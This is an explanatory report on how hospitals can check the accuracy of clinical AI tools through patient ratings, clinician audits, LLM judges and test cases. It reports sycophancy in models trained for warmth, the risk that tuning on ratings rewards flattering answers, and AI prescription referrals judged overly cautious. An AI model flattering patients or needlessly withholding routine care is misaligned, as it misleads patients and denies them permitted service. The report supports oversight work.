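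Each model mentioned at least one relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or more, but fewer than 34.5% of participants using a model named one in their final answer, and the control group did better. Participants often gave the models incomplete information, so failing to recognise errors wasn't the only problem.

### Length, warmth and labels

Patients' ratings also depend on things other than accuracy, which sometimes affect ratings more than accuracy does. If ratings depended only on accuracy, it would matter less that patients miss some wrong answers, because a large enough survey could still show a model getting worse.

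For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Each read replies to hypothetical patient messages about a medication refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which physicians checked for accuracy. On a five-point scale, the AI replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for the reader felt. The AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed, and Cavalier and colleagues think they probably came across as more empathetic. The survey can't show which of these features raised the scores.

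Length can't be the whole explanation, because the AI answers in the HealthTap experiment were no longer than the doctors' answers and still scored higher. Warmth is another plausible explanation. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) pooled four comparisons and found that AI replies scored about one standard deviation higher on empathy, a large gap. The results for satisfaction were mixed, and none of the ten studies in the review was a randomised trial.

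Telling people that AI was involved, however, lowers their ratings. In the standard earlier experiment, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical advice and said that it came from a physician, AI or both. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved, even alongside a physician, and in the second of the two studies they were less willing to follow it. The effects were fairly small. The Duke survey found the same pattern, with satisfaction 0.13 points lower for messages labelled as AI-written than for those labelled as human-written, regardless of who wrote them.

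In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) repeated the comparison with 1,502 US adults, preregistering their predictions and analysis plan before they collected data. On a five-point scale, advice scored 3.53 for credibility when it was attributed to a human nurse, 3.13 when attributed to an "AI nurse" and 3.21 when attributed to ChatGPT. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't correctly name the source, so the effect may be smaller among real patients, who can easily overlook a label.

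The same experiment also varied whether the advice was what people would expect. Both versions were accurate, but people rated the surprising version lower, by 0.20 points for advice about diet and 0.48 points for advice about chest pain. The surprising advice about chest pain was to treat acid reflux, because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Some of the false alarms a hospital receives will therefore probably be about correct advice that patients did not expect.

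If a hospital starts labelling AI drafts in March, its ratings may fall in April even though the model and its error rate haven't changed. If the vendor then makes the drafts longer and friendlier, the ratings may recover, again without any change in accuracy. The hospital should at least limit its comparisons to ratings of messages that carried the same label.

### What patients can judge

In all these experiments, people judged advice about someone else, usually a fictional patient, so they had none of the private knowledge that allowed the patients in the previous section to find false diagnoses in their notes. The experiments therefore measured the kind of judgement that patients are worst placed to make.

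Patients know their own history, visits and symptoms well, but they are much less able to judge whether a diagnosis or a dose is right. In the invented metformin case, the patient could notice that 1,000 mg was not the dose her doctor had told her to take. If the doctor had instead accepted a model's recommendation of 1,000 mg and told her to take that, the note, the prescription and her memory would all have matched. Unless she knew how her kidneys affect the drug, she would have had no reason to object until she felt ill.

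Patients also see only one answer each. Bean and colleagues report that two participants sent a model very similar messages about symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The inconsistency is obvious when the two conversations are compared, but each participant could see only their own.

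In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) developed a ten-item trust questionnaire, with a four-item short form, and tested it on 385 UK adults who had just received AI advice about symptoms. Its scores were more closely related than those of older, general trust scales to whether people followed the advice. A hospital could use it to estimate how many patients would act on a wrong answer, but would still need another way to find the wrong answers.

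Someone with clinical knowledge therefore has to answer questions about diagnosis and dose. Clinicians miss errors too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* showed this for wrong advice with a citation that seemed to support it.

### Why tuning a model to its ratings is dangerous

A model's average patient rating can rise even as it makes more errors, because changes in style can raise the average more than the extra errors lower it. This is a risk when vendors use ratings to improve the model as well as to monitor it, for example by training it on highly rated replies or keeping whichever prompt gets the best scores. Vendors may do this because patient ratings are plentiful and easy to collect.

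If a new version writes warmer replies but its share of low-accuracy answers rises from 5% to 15%, patients could still rate it higher than the old one. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, a low-accuracy answer scored only 0.20 points below a high-accuracy one on trustworthiness, so ten more such answers in every hundred would lower the average by 0.02 points. The AI replies at Duke scored 0.30 points higher on satisfaction than the human ones. If the warmer style brought even a tenth of that gain, it would more than offset the loss from the extra low-accuracy answers.

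Errors that are more obvious would lower the average more, but perhaps still not enough to offset the Duke gain. Denecke and Gabarron found that inaccurate advice lowered trust by about two points on a seven-point scale, or about 1.3 points on a five-point one. Ten more of those errors per hundred would lower the average by 0.13, which is less than half of the Duke gain. The studies used different questions, so this is only a rough estimate.

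It also assumes that warmth and accuracy are separate, so that the extra errors have some other cause. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) suggests that the warmth itself can cause them. The paper reports that models trained to be warmer became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The instructions for making responses warmer called for reassurance and validating the user's feelings while preserving every factual detail. So training on warmer responses can make a model less accurate even if the facts in each response are unchanged.

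Landrum and colleagues' results point to another risk. If patients mark down correct advice that surprises them, tuning a model on their ratings rewards it for agreeing with what they already believe. The model could then confirm a patient's own diagnosis or reassure someone who needs an urgent test. None of these studies tuned a clinical model on patient ratings and then counted its errors, so the size of the risk in practice is unknown. But the ratings wouldn't reveal such errors, so anyone who tunes a model this way needs a measure of accuracy that the tuning doesn't use.

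### How much better questions could help

Lay people's ability to detect errors is still well above zero. Denecke and Gabarron's participants rejected wrong advice about four times as often as correct advice. Bean and colleagues also saw some users steer a conversation away from a model's mistakes, and one user seemed to hold back information to test the model's suggestions.

Weak individual judgements can be useful when many people judge the same text. If 20 people read the same answer in a patient leaflet, Denecke and Gabarron's averages imply that about 12 would reject it if it is wrong and 3 if it is right. Some right and wrong answers had closer rejection rates. For example, 30% of participants rejected a correct answer about a child's fever, while 42% rejected the wrong headache advice. Pooling judgements is also rarely possible for visit notes and personal replies, which usually have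 only one patient to judge them.

There is little experimental evidence that asking patients about specific facts helps more than asking for an overall rating, though it is reasonable to expect that it would. The closest evidence comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, in which people classified samples with help from an AI that made mistakes. Of those who had received information about AI errors, 93% later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, and people who said they noticed errors may not have identified the right ones. The task also didn't involve judging medical advice.

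Direct questions are not enough on their own. Shekar and colleagues asked people whether each answer was valid, and people still accepted 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers. Questions about facts the patient already knows, such as "Is this the dose you were taking before the visit?", are more promising. A hospital could test them by randomly giving half its patients a general question about their note and the other half a list of specific ones. It could then compare the replies with a clinician's audit of the same notes against the recordings.

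## Clinician audits of real outputs

A hospital can have clinicians audit its model's outputs to estimate how often the model gets a dose or a diagnosis wrong. The hospital must first decide what counts as an error, which outputs to sample and what to compare them with. These choices affect the measured error rate, sometimes more than a change in the model would.

### The UC Davis pilot

Few audits of this kind have been published, and Ekstrom describes systematic error analyses of AI scribes as rare. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes an audit that UC Davis Health carried out during a two-month trial of a scribe in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians volunteered to use the scribe and produced 7,545 notes with it. The hospital asked each of them to rate 20 drafts on a short online form, ten on each of two days. They rated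 356 in total, 4.7% of all the notes.

The form covered four kinds of error. For each error, the physician rated the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

| Error | What the form asked about | Drafts with the error | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Information the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | Wrong information that nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
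| Accidental inclusion | Things said in the visit but recorded wrongly or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | Content or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. Omissions were the most common error, but a larger share of the hallucinations were serious (9 of 41, compared with 7 of 64 omissions). One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the physician had not proposed, and another wrongly said that a patient had diabetes. The physicians rated both errors 4, and they gave a 5 to a wrong statement that a patient should continue their current metformin dose.

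The form defined only the two ends of the scale, so the ratings in between depended on each physician's judgement. A false statement that a patient was taking methadone got a 3, but another physician could easily have given it a 4, which would have moved the draft into the serious group. In the published counts, a rating of 0 also seems to mean no error, although one example rated 0 was advice on substance abuse that the physician never gave. That advice may have been harmless, but a hospital would still want to know how often its scribe invents content.

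UC Davis also combined the four ratings into a quality score. A draft starts with one point for each kind of error and loses 0.2 for each step of severity, so a perfect draft scores 4. The median was 4.0, and 68% of drafts had a perfect score. But a draft with a single error of the highest severity still scores 3, so a hospital that tracks the average could easily miss a rise in dangerous errors. The share of drafts with a serious error is a better figure to track.

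Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the rating form, which doesn't include any time spent checking the draft against a recording. They rated drafts of their own visits from memory, a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. They would probably notice a wrong treatment plan, but would be much less likely to notice that the draft omitted a symptom they had also forgotten.

Most physicians also fell short of their quota of 20 drafts despite repeated reminders, and the median was 11. If they skipped the form on their busiest days or after their most complicated visits, the sample lacks the drafts most likely to contain errors, since the limited evidence that Ekstrom reviewed suggests that scribes are less accurate in more complex visits. The volunteers were also early adopters, who may use a scribe differently from their colleagues.

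The sample also underrepresented heavy users, because most physicians rated roughly the same number of notes even though they produced between 10 and 809 each. The heaviest user wrote more than a tenth of all the notes but counted for little more than an occasional user. The 5.3% is therefore closer to an average across physicians than to the share of all 7,545 drafts with a serious error.

### Checking against the recording

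A reviewer with the recording or a transcript doesn't have to rely on memory. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) set out a procedure a hospital could copy. They had a language model write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations in a research dataset, and recruited 50 doctors to check them. Two doctors read each note sentence by sentence and marked anything the transcript didn't support as a hallucination. They then checked the transcript and marked any clinically relevant sentence missing from the note as an omission. An error was "major" if it could change the diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. When the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician decided.

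The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), 84 of them major. They also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), 286 of them major. These percentages look small because they are per sentence. The same counts average 0.42 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note, so an audit report has to state its unit.

The major errors come to about 0.8 per note, compared with about 0.17 per draft at UC Davis, even counting every error rated 3 or higher. Some of this gap comes from the studies' designs rather than from how carefully people checked. Asgari and colleagues tested 18 combinations of prompts and workflows, some of them poor, and one forgotten topic could count as several omitted sentences. The UC Davis form allowed only one error of each kind per draft. But the gap is wide enough that a hospital shouldn't compare its memory-based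 rate with another hospital's transcript-based one.

The same experiments show why clinicians need to repeat an audit after the prompt changes. In one, the developers had the model extract the facts from the transcript before writing the note. Across 25 notes, major hallucinations rose from 4 under an earlier prompt to 25, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47.

To check visit notes against the recordings, a hospital has to draw its sample before it deletes them. UC Davis Health keeps recordings for ten days at most, so weekly sampling would work there, but most recordings would be gone by the time of a quarterly audit. Reviewers check a chart summary against the chart itself, and they have to read much of the chart to find what the summary left out.

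### Why some outputs need two reviewers

Clinicians often disagree about whether an output is correct. In a Mayo Clinic study, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated AI-drafted replies to 51 patient messages. They could see the patients' records but not which of three systems had written each draft. The study measured their agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa was 0.61 for empathy and 0.53 for overall quality, but only 0.25 for correctness.

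The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each find a serious error in 5 of the same 100 notes, but only 2 of those notes overlap. They agree on 94 notes: the 2 that both flagged and the 92 that neither did. If each had flagged 5% of notes at random, they would have agreed on 90.5% on average. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37. An audit report with "94% agreement" would look reassuring even though the reviewers disagreed about 6 of the 8 notes that either of them flagged.

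Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all outputs are good, because there is little variation for raters to agree on. That may explain part of the Mayo result. Even so, a hospital with a single reviewer can't tell whether its error rate rose because the model got worse or because a stricter doctor took over the audit. If a second clinician rates perhaps a fifth of the sample without seeing the first rating, the hospital can measure the disagreement, and a third clinician can settle the cases where the disagreement matters. Penda Health's physician panel is a larger version of this review.

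### Which outputs to review

A random draw from the log of all outputs gives every note the same chance of selection, including notes from busy days and from doctors who never volunteer. Reviewers can estimate an error rate for the whole hospital only from a sample in which each note's chance of selection is known.

Notes don't all need the same chance of being selected for review. Suppose 10% of visits involve an interpreter and 12% of those notes have a serious error, compared with 4% of the rest. The overall rate is 4.8%. A simple random sample of 400 notes would include only about 40 from interpreted visits, too few to say much about their error rate. The hospital can instead review 200 notes from each group. It will then find serious errors in about 8% of the 400 notes, which overstates the overall rate because interpreted visits make up half the sample but only a tenth of all visits.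 Weighting each group by its true share corrects this (0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.8%).

Ekstrom suggests investigating such differences by checking the scribe's steps in order. The auditor first compares the speech recognition's word error rates across languages, accents and dialects, then checks whether the scribe attributes statements to the right speaker, and finally looks for clinical content missing from the note. If the interpreted visits have more errors, the auditor can then tell which part of the scribe to fix.

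Reviewers should also check suspect outputs, such as notes that doctors edited heavily or patients complained about. These reviews find more errors per hour than random checks and can uncover kinds of error missing from the review form. But they can't give an overall error rate, and if a hospital mixes them into its random sample, the measured rate will rise whenever patients complain more.

### How much a sample can show

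With 19 serious errors in 356 drafts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of serious errors runs from about 3.4% to 8.2%. The upper limit is more than twice the lower limit.

Even this is too narrow, because it treats the 356 drafts as independent. Drafts from one physician resemble each other, and the same person rated them all. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by

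1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of drafts per physician and ρ is the correlation between two drafts from the same physician. With about 12 drafts each and a correlation of 0.05, which is only a guess here, the 356 drafts carry about as much information as 230 independent ones. The interval becomes roughly 3.1% to 9.0%. Reviewing a few notes from each of many doctors therefore tells the hospital more than reviewing many notes from a few.

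Suppose a hospital reviews 300 outputs and finds no serious errors. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this would be about 5% (0.99^300). So the sample can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%, or nearly 1,000 notes with a serious error each year at a hospital that produces 100,000. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a sample with no serious errors is 3 divided by the number of outputs reviewed.

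Rare errors are harder to catch by random sampling. If one output in 1,000 gives a lethal dose, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of containing such an output (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). For a 95% chance, the hospital would have to review about 3,000 outputs. Prepared test cases suit such errors better because clinicians can set up the dangerous situation deliberately.

Comparing error rates between two periods also takes many notes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital needs about 435 notes in each period. With 100 notes per period, it would miss that rise nearly three times out of four. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 notes per period. UC Davis collected only 356 ratings in its whole pilot, even though the raters had volunteered and were sent reminders.

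### Why a doctor's signature is not an audit

In principle, doctors already audit every note by reading it before they sign, but the evidence on how well they catch errors is discouraging. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors in the AI-drafted replies from Biro and colleagues' simulation: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach virus. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the last error.

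At least 13 physicians missed each error, and the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PC Med Project. Only one physician corrected all four faulty drafts. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% considered them safe to use.

The physicians in the simulation were answering invented patients and might have been more careful with their own. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and Biro and colleagues point out that people become less watchful as a machine becomes more reliable. Physicians may therefore catch a smaller share of errors when only one draft in 50 is wrong. The earlier experiments with mammograms and with misleading citations also found that clinicians often accept wrong suggestions. Ekstrom says it is still an open question whether they are as uncritical of a note about a visit they have just conducted.

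Even a doctor who catches most errors doesn't record the information an audit needs. When the doctor corrects a dose and signs the note, nobody records the type of error or how serious it could have been, and an error the doctor misses leaves no record. An auditor checks the note against the recording and fills in a form even when nothing is wrong, so the hospital learns how many notes were checked as well as how many had errors.

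UC Davis audited drafts, so its serious-error rate measures the scribe's performance before anyone corrects its work. Applied to all 7,545 drafts, that rate implies that about 400 contained a serious error. The number of these errors that remained in signed notes is unknown. If physicians missed two-thirds of them, as in the simulation, about 270 remained. If physicians caught every error in the drafts they edited, and left faulty drafts unedited as often as other drafts, the number would be about 60. An audit of signed notes would show how many errors patients are exposed to, but a hospital also needs to audit drafts to find out whether the model has changed.

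### What edits show

Vendors can measure how much of each draft a doctor changes, at almost no cost to the hospital. At UC Davis, the vendor supplied this figure for 960 notes. The median was 9.0% of words changed, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Such a wide range must partly reflect taste. The three ear, nose and throat surgeons in the pilot found no errors in the 26 drafts they rated, but the median edit in their specialty was 34.4%. Family doctors changed a median of only 8.3%, although some of their drafts scored as low as 1.8 out of 4. This comparison is weak, because the edit data and the ratings may come from different notes, and only 21 of the surgeons' notes had edit data. But the pattern is plausible, since a surgeon who rewrites every history in a preferred style changes hundreds of words, while correcting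 1,000 mg to 500 mg in a 400-word note changes 0.25% of it.

A doctor can also edit a draft without correcting its error. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, at most 45% of physicians sent any given faulty draft unedited, but at least 65% missed its error. So at least one in five edited the draft but left the error in. In an edit log, those replies would appear as reviewed and revised.

A change in how much one doctor edits is more informative than the amount of editing at any one time, because the doctor's taste probably stays about the same. Taylor proposes tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes. If the share of unedited notes rises from 15% to 40%, the scribe may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading the notes, and the edit log looks the same in both cases. Checking a small sample of unedited notes against their recordings would distinguish these explanations.

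### Utah's first 250 renewals

Utah requires physicians to review an AI system's early cases before it can work with less supervision. Since January 2026, people in the state have been able to renew some existing prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic. At the launch, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the AI would handle that class on its own. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes an intermediate stage, when physicians review the next 1,000 requests in each group after the renewals have gone out.

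The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes a phased plan for AI prescription renewals. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each one soon afterwards. In the third, the AI renews prescriptions with less supervision, but clinicians still check a random sample. The letter was a reply to 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, who had asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, on the grounds that physicians were still reviewing every case.

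The pilot does not seem to have left the first phase. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, described a physician as approving every renewal. Low volume may be one reason. Nonalgorithmic, citing data that Doctronic gave the state, writes that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached it. Utah is nevertheless extending the approach. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a second refill service, August AI, whose prescribers will also review refills beforehand in the first phase, then afterwards in later phases.

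Phase one comes closer to an audit than ordinary sign-off does, because Doctronic has to report disagreements to the state and grade their risk. About three months in, it had graded every reported disagreement as minor-to-moderate or lower, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

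The 91% is weaker evidence than it seems. The physicians judged from the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI never asked about a new symptom, a physician might approve the renewal too. They also saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, which makes automation bias more likely. They work for Doctronic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although the state has begun an independent review. A stronger check would have outside physicians interview a random sample of the patients again and decide on each renewal without seeing the AI's recommendation.

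The threshold of 250 is also low for detecting rare harms. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 in a class, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. If they still found none after all 1,250 reviews, that limit would fall to about 0.24%. Neither figure would apply once Doctronic changed the underlying model, so the random checks in the third phase matter more for long-term safety than the number of cases reviewed at the start.

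### Language models as judges

Listening to 435 recordings of 20 minutes each would take 145 hours. Hospitals and researchers have therefore begun to use LLM judges, which can grade every output by the next morning. They give the judge the draft, the transcript or chart, and written criteria, and it returns a score or a list of errors.

Stanford clinicians already routinely use ChatEHR, a tool that answers questions about a patient's record, and they most often ask it for summaries. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, ran an automated check on 10% of sessions from the tool's first three months of wide release. The check splits each summary into single facts and looks for each one in the record. It found an average of 0.73 hallucinations (facts with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (facts that contradict it) per summary.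 The check only examines facts that appear in the summary, so it can't detect omissions, which were the most common error at UC Davis.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models as judges. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compared, judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten studies for which it was compared. Agreement was highest on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. A judge that checked individual statements in hospital summaries agreed with experts on 89% of them, while one that rated mental health counselling agreed 73% of the time.

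A high agreement rate can be nearly useless for showing whether a judge catches rare errors. If 5% of notes contain a serious error, a judge that passes every note agrees with clinicians 95% of the time. Agreement also depends on which clinicians set the standard. Li and colleagues cite a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Another judge had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts but 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered, which is worrying because auditors are looking for such alterations.

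Judge models also tend to favour long, fluent and confident text, and some invent faults or misdescribe the output they are grading. A judge from the same family as the deployed model may miss the errors that family tends to make. Two-thirds of the studies in the review used an OpenAI model as a judge. A hospital whose scribe runs on an OpenAI model would do better to use another company's model as the judge, though models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

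### Correcting the judge with a clinician sample

A hospital can use a biased judge if it measures the bias. Suppose the judge grades all 10,000 notes from one quarter and flags 8% as having a serious error. Clinicians then review a random 400 of the same notes against the recordings, without seeing the judge's verdicts. In these 400 the judge flagged 9%, and the clinicians find errors in 5%. So the judge overstated the rate by 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 notes is

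8% + (5% − 9%) = 4%

The clinicians have to review notes that the judge passed as well as notes that it flagged. If they reviewed only the flagged notes, they could remove false alarms but would not find the problems the judge missed.

The correction removes the bias but doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. Suppose the clinicians found 20 notes with errors and the judge flagged 36, of which 15 were the same. The two disagreed about 26 notes, more than the 20 with errors. The 95% interval around the corrected 4% is then about 2.5 points either way, while the clinicians' 5% alone would have an interval of about 2.1 points either way. Adding only part of the correction narrows the interval. The best weight for these numbers is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 5% + 0.4 × (8% − 9%), or 4.6%, give or take about 1.8 points.

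The judge is more useful for choosing which notes clinicians should read. It flagged 800 of the 10,000 notes and passed 9,200. Suppose the clinicians review 200 from each group and find errors in 42% of the flagged notes and 1.5% of the others. Weighting the groups by size gives an overall error rate of 0.08 × 42% + 0.92 × 1.5%, or about 4.7%, give or take 1.6 points, for the same 400 reviews. The clinicians also see 87 faulty notes instead of 20, so they have far more examples for working out what is going wrong. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the notes that the judge passed, because the clinicians found only three errors among them.

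Clinicians have to review a fresh sample each quarter, and again whenever the judge or the scribe changes, to check that these corrections still hold. The judge is a language model that its vendor can update, and a new version of the scribe may make errors that the judge is worse at detecting.

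## Test cases run on the live model

Audits and patient reports rely on care that has already been given, so if an update makes a model worse, they can reveal its errors only after some patients have been exposed to them. Clinicians can run test cases on the deployed model whenever something changes, without waiting for real patients.

### Writing a case and running it

Each case needs an input and a marking key. The input is a recording of a staged consultation for a scribe, an invented chart for a chart summariser, and a message from a dummy patient's portal account for a tool that drafts replies. The key lists what the output must contain, what it must not contain and what doesn't matter. For the invented patient on metformin, the key would require 500 mg twice a day, fail any other dose and allow the dose to appear anywhere in the note.

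Answer keys can be wrong too. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added false statements to 10,932 medical questions to see whether models would abandon correct answers. The statements were supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged, but a panel of clinicians, students and researchers who checked a sample judged that they did so in only 84.3% of reviews. A hospital with keys that unreliable would often blame the model for errors in the key. It can reduce the problem by having two clinicians answer each case separately and rewriting or dropping the cases on which they disagree.

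The cases have to go through the same screen, prompts and data connections that staff use, because a few words in a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. A Mount Sinai-led study in Communications Medicine (September 2026) tested whether 20 openly downloadable models would follow unsafe clinical instructions. Adding a brief safety reminder cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, according to Market Business News. A hospital that ran its cases in a vendor's demonstration window, with a different prompt, could misjudge its live model's error rate by a similar amount.

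*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers use a locked model version and choose settings that make its output less random. A hospital monitoring a live model should keep the settings staff use, or it will test a more consistent system than the one in use. The primer also suggests keeping each case separate from earlier ones, and hospitals should do the same, because information from one case can affect the model's answer to the next. Dummy patients need clear labels in the record system so that pharmacies don't fill their prescriptions.

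The hospital runs the whole set before it accepts a new model version, prompt or note template. It also needs scheduled runs, since vendors don't announce every change. With monthly runs, an unannounced change would go undetected for about two weeks on average. A nightly run of 20 cases could reveal a gross failure by the next morning.

### What belongs in the set

A set of 200 cases for a model that advises clinicians might look like this, though the numbers are only an illustration.

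| Kind of case | Number | Example | Why it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80 | A repeat prescription for blood pressure tablets | A fault here would affect the most patients |
| Rare and dangerous | 50 | A headache caused by a bleed around the brain | A random audit seldom contains one |
| Past failures | 30 | A dose the model once doubled | An update can bring an old error back |
| Variants | 40 | The same chest pain case in Spanish | A good average can hide worse answers for one group |

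The total score on such a set does not estimate the error rate in care, because emergencies are a quarter of the test cases but might be only one in a thousand real questions. The hospital should report the score for each group of cases separately, and missing even one emergency that the previous version caught may be reason enough to hold back an update.

Dangerous cases should make up a large share of the test set. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an independent test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool launched in January 2026. The researchers concluded that the tool may fail to send users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases, and that language models were least safe at the clinical extremes. Testing mostly moderate cases could have missed this.

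The set also needs cases where the right answer is to do nothing, or a model could score well by recommending a scan for everyone. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Clalit Health Services in Israel built 225 scenarios from 15 recommendations by Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unnecessary tests and treatments. In an example from the Russian news report *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026), a young man whose back hurts after he lifted furniture needs no imaging, but a woman who has had breast cancer and has new back pain at night may need it. Six models answered every scenario three times. They recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of cases and withheld necessary care in 0.6%.

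The unnecessary recommendations were concentrated in thyroid ultrasound and routine heart tracings. In the contested scenarios, one model recommended the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another did so 80% of the time. But two American medical bodies disagree about how to investigate thyroid nodules smaller than 1 cm, so some of the second model's recommendations may follow a different guideline from the answer key. Clinicians could accept either answer in such cases and watch only for changes, since a switch from one guideline to the other will still change patients' care.

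Some charts in the test set should contain a mistake, because real charts do. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, adding one false sentence reduced average accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%. When the sentence seemed to come from an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, the models changed 69.5% of their originally correct answers. Each false sentence supported a particular wrong answer, so ordinary chart errors would probably reduce accuracy less. Still, a summariser could realistically repeat a false allergy from an old discharge note, and a clinician can write a test case for that in ten minutes.

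For the language and demographic variants, clinicians change one detail and keep the medical facts the same, so they can compare the model's two answers directly. A few details change the correct answer (a drug may be safe for a man but unsafe for a pregnant woman), and those variants need their own answer key.

### Keeping some cases secret

The hospital should keep perhaps a third of the test cases secret from the vendor and from the staff who adjust the prompts. People who can see a failed case will fix the model's answer to it, sometimes with a rule that helps no other patient. Published cases can also end up in a model's training data, as McKinney and colleagues warn. If the pass rate on the open cases rises from 92% to 97% over a year while the rate on the secret ones stays at 91%, the improvement is mostly confined to the cases people could see.

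Secret cases become less secret with use, so clinicians have to replace some of them regularly. Each run may send the cases through the vendor's servers, and staff who investigate a failure learn what the case was. A new case has no earlier result, so clinicians need to run it on the old version as well or leave it out of the first comparison.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the old version gets 184 of the 200 cases right (92%) and the updated version gets 175 right (87.5%).

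| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 172 | 12 | 184 |
| Old version wrong | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Total | 175 | 25 | 200 |

If the hospital treated these as results from two unrelated samples, the p-value would be about 0.14. In other words, two equally good versions would differ by this much about one time in seven. But both versions answered the same cases, and the 185 cases with unchanged results give no information about which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the 15 that changed. If the versions were equally good, each of those 15 would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like 15 coin tosses. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is

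p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 1,152 / 32,768 ≈ 0.035

The four numbers in brackets give the number of ways to get zero, one, two or three heads in 15 tosses. The hospital has fairly good evidence that the update made the model worse on these cases, by about 1 to 8 percentage points.

A clinician then has to read the 12 new failures. If no cases improve, five new failures give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03. One newly missed heart attack will therefore never be statistically significant on its own, but it may be a better reason to delay an update than 12 badly worded replies.

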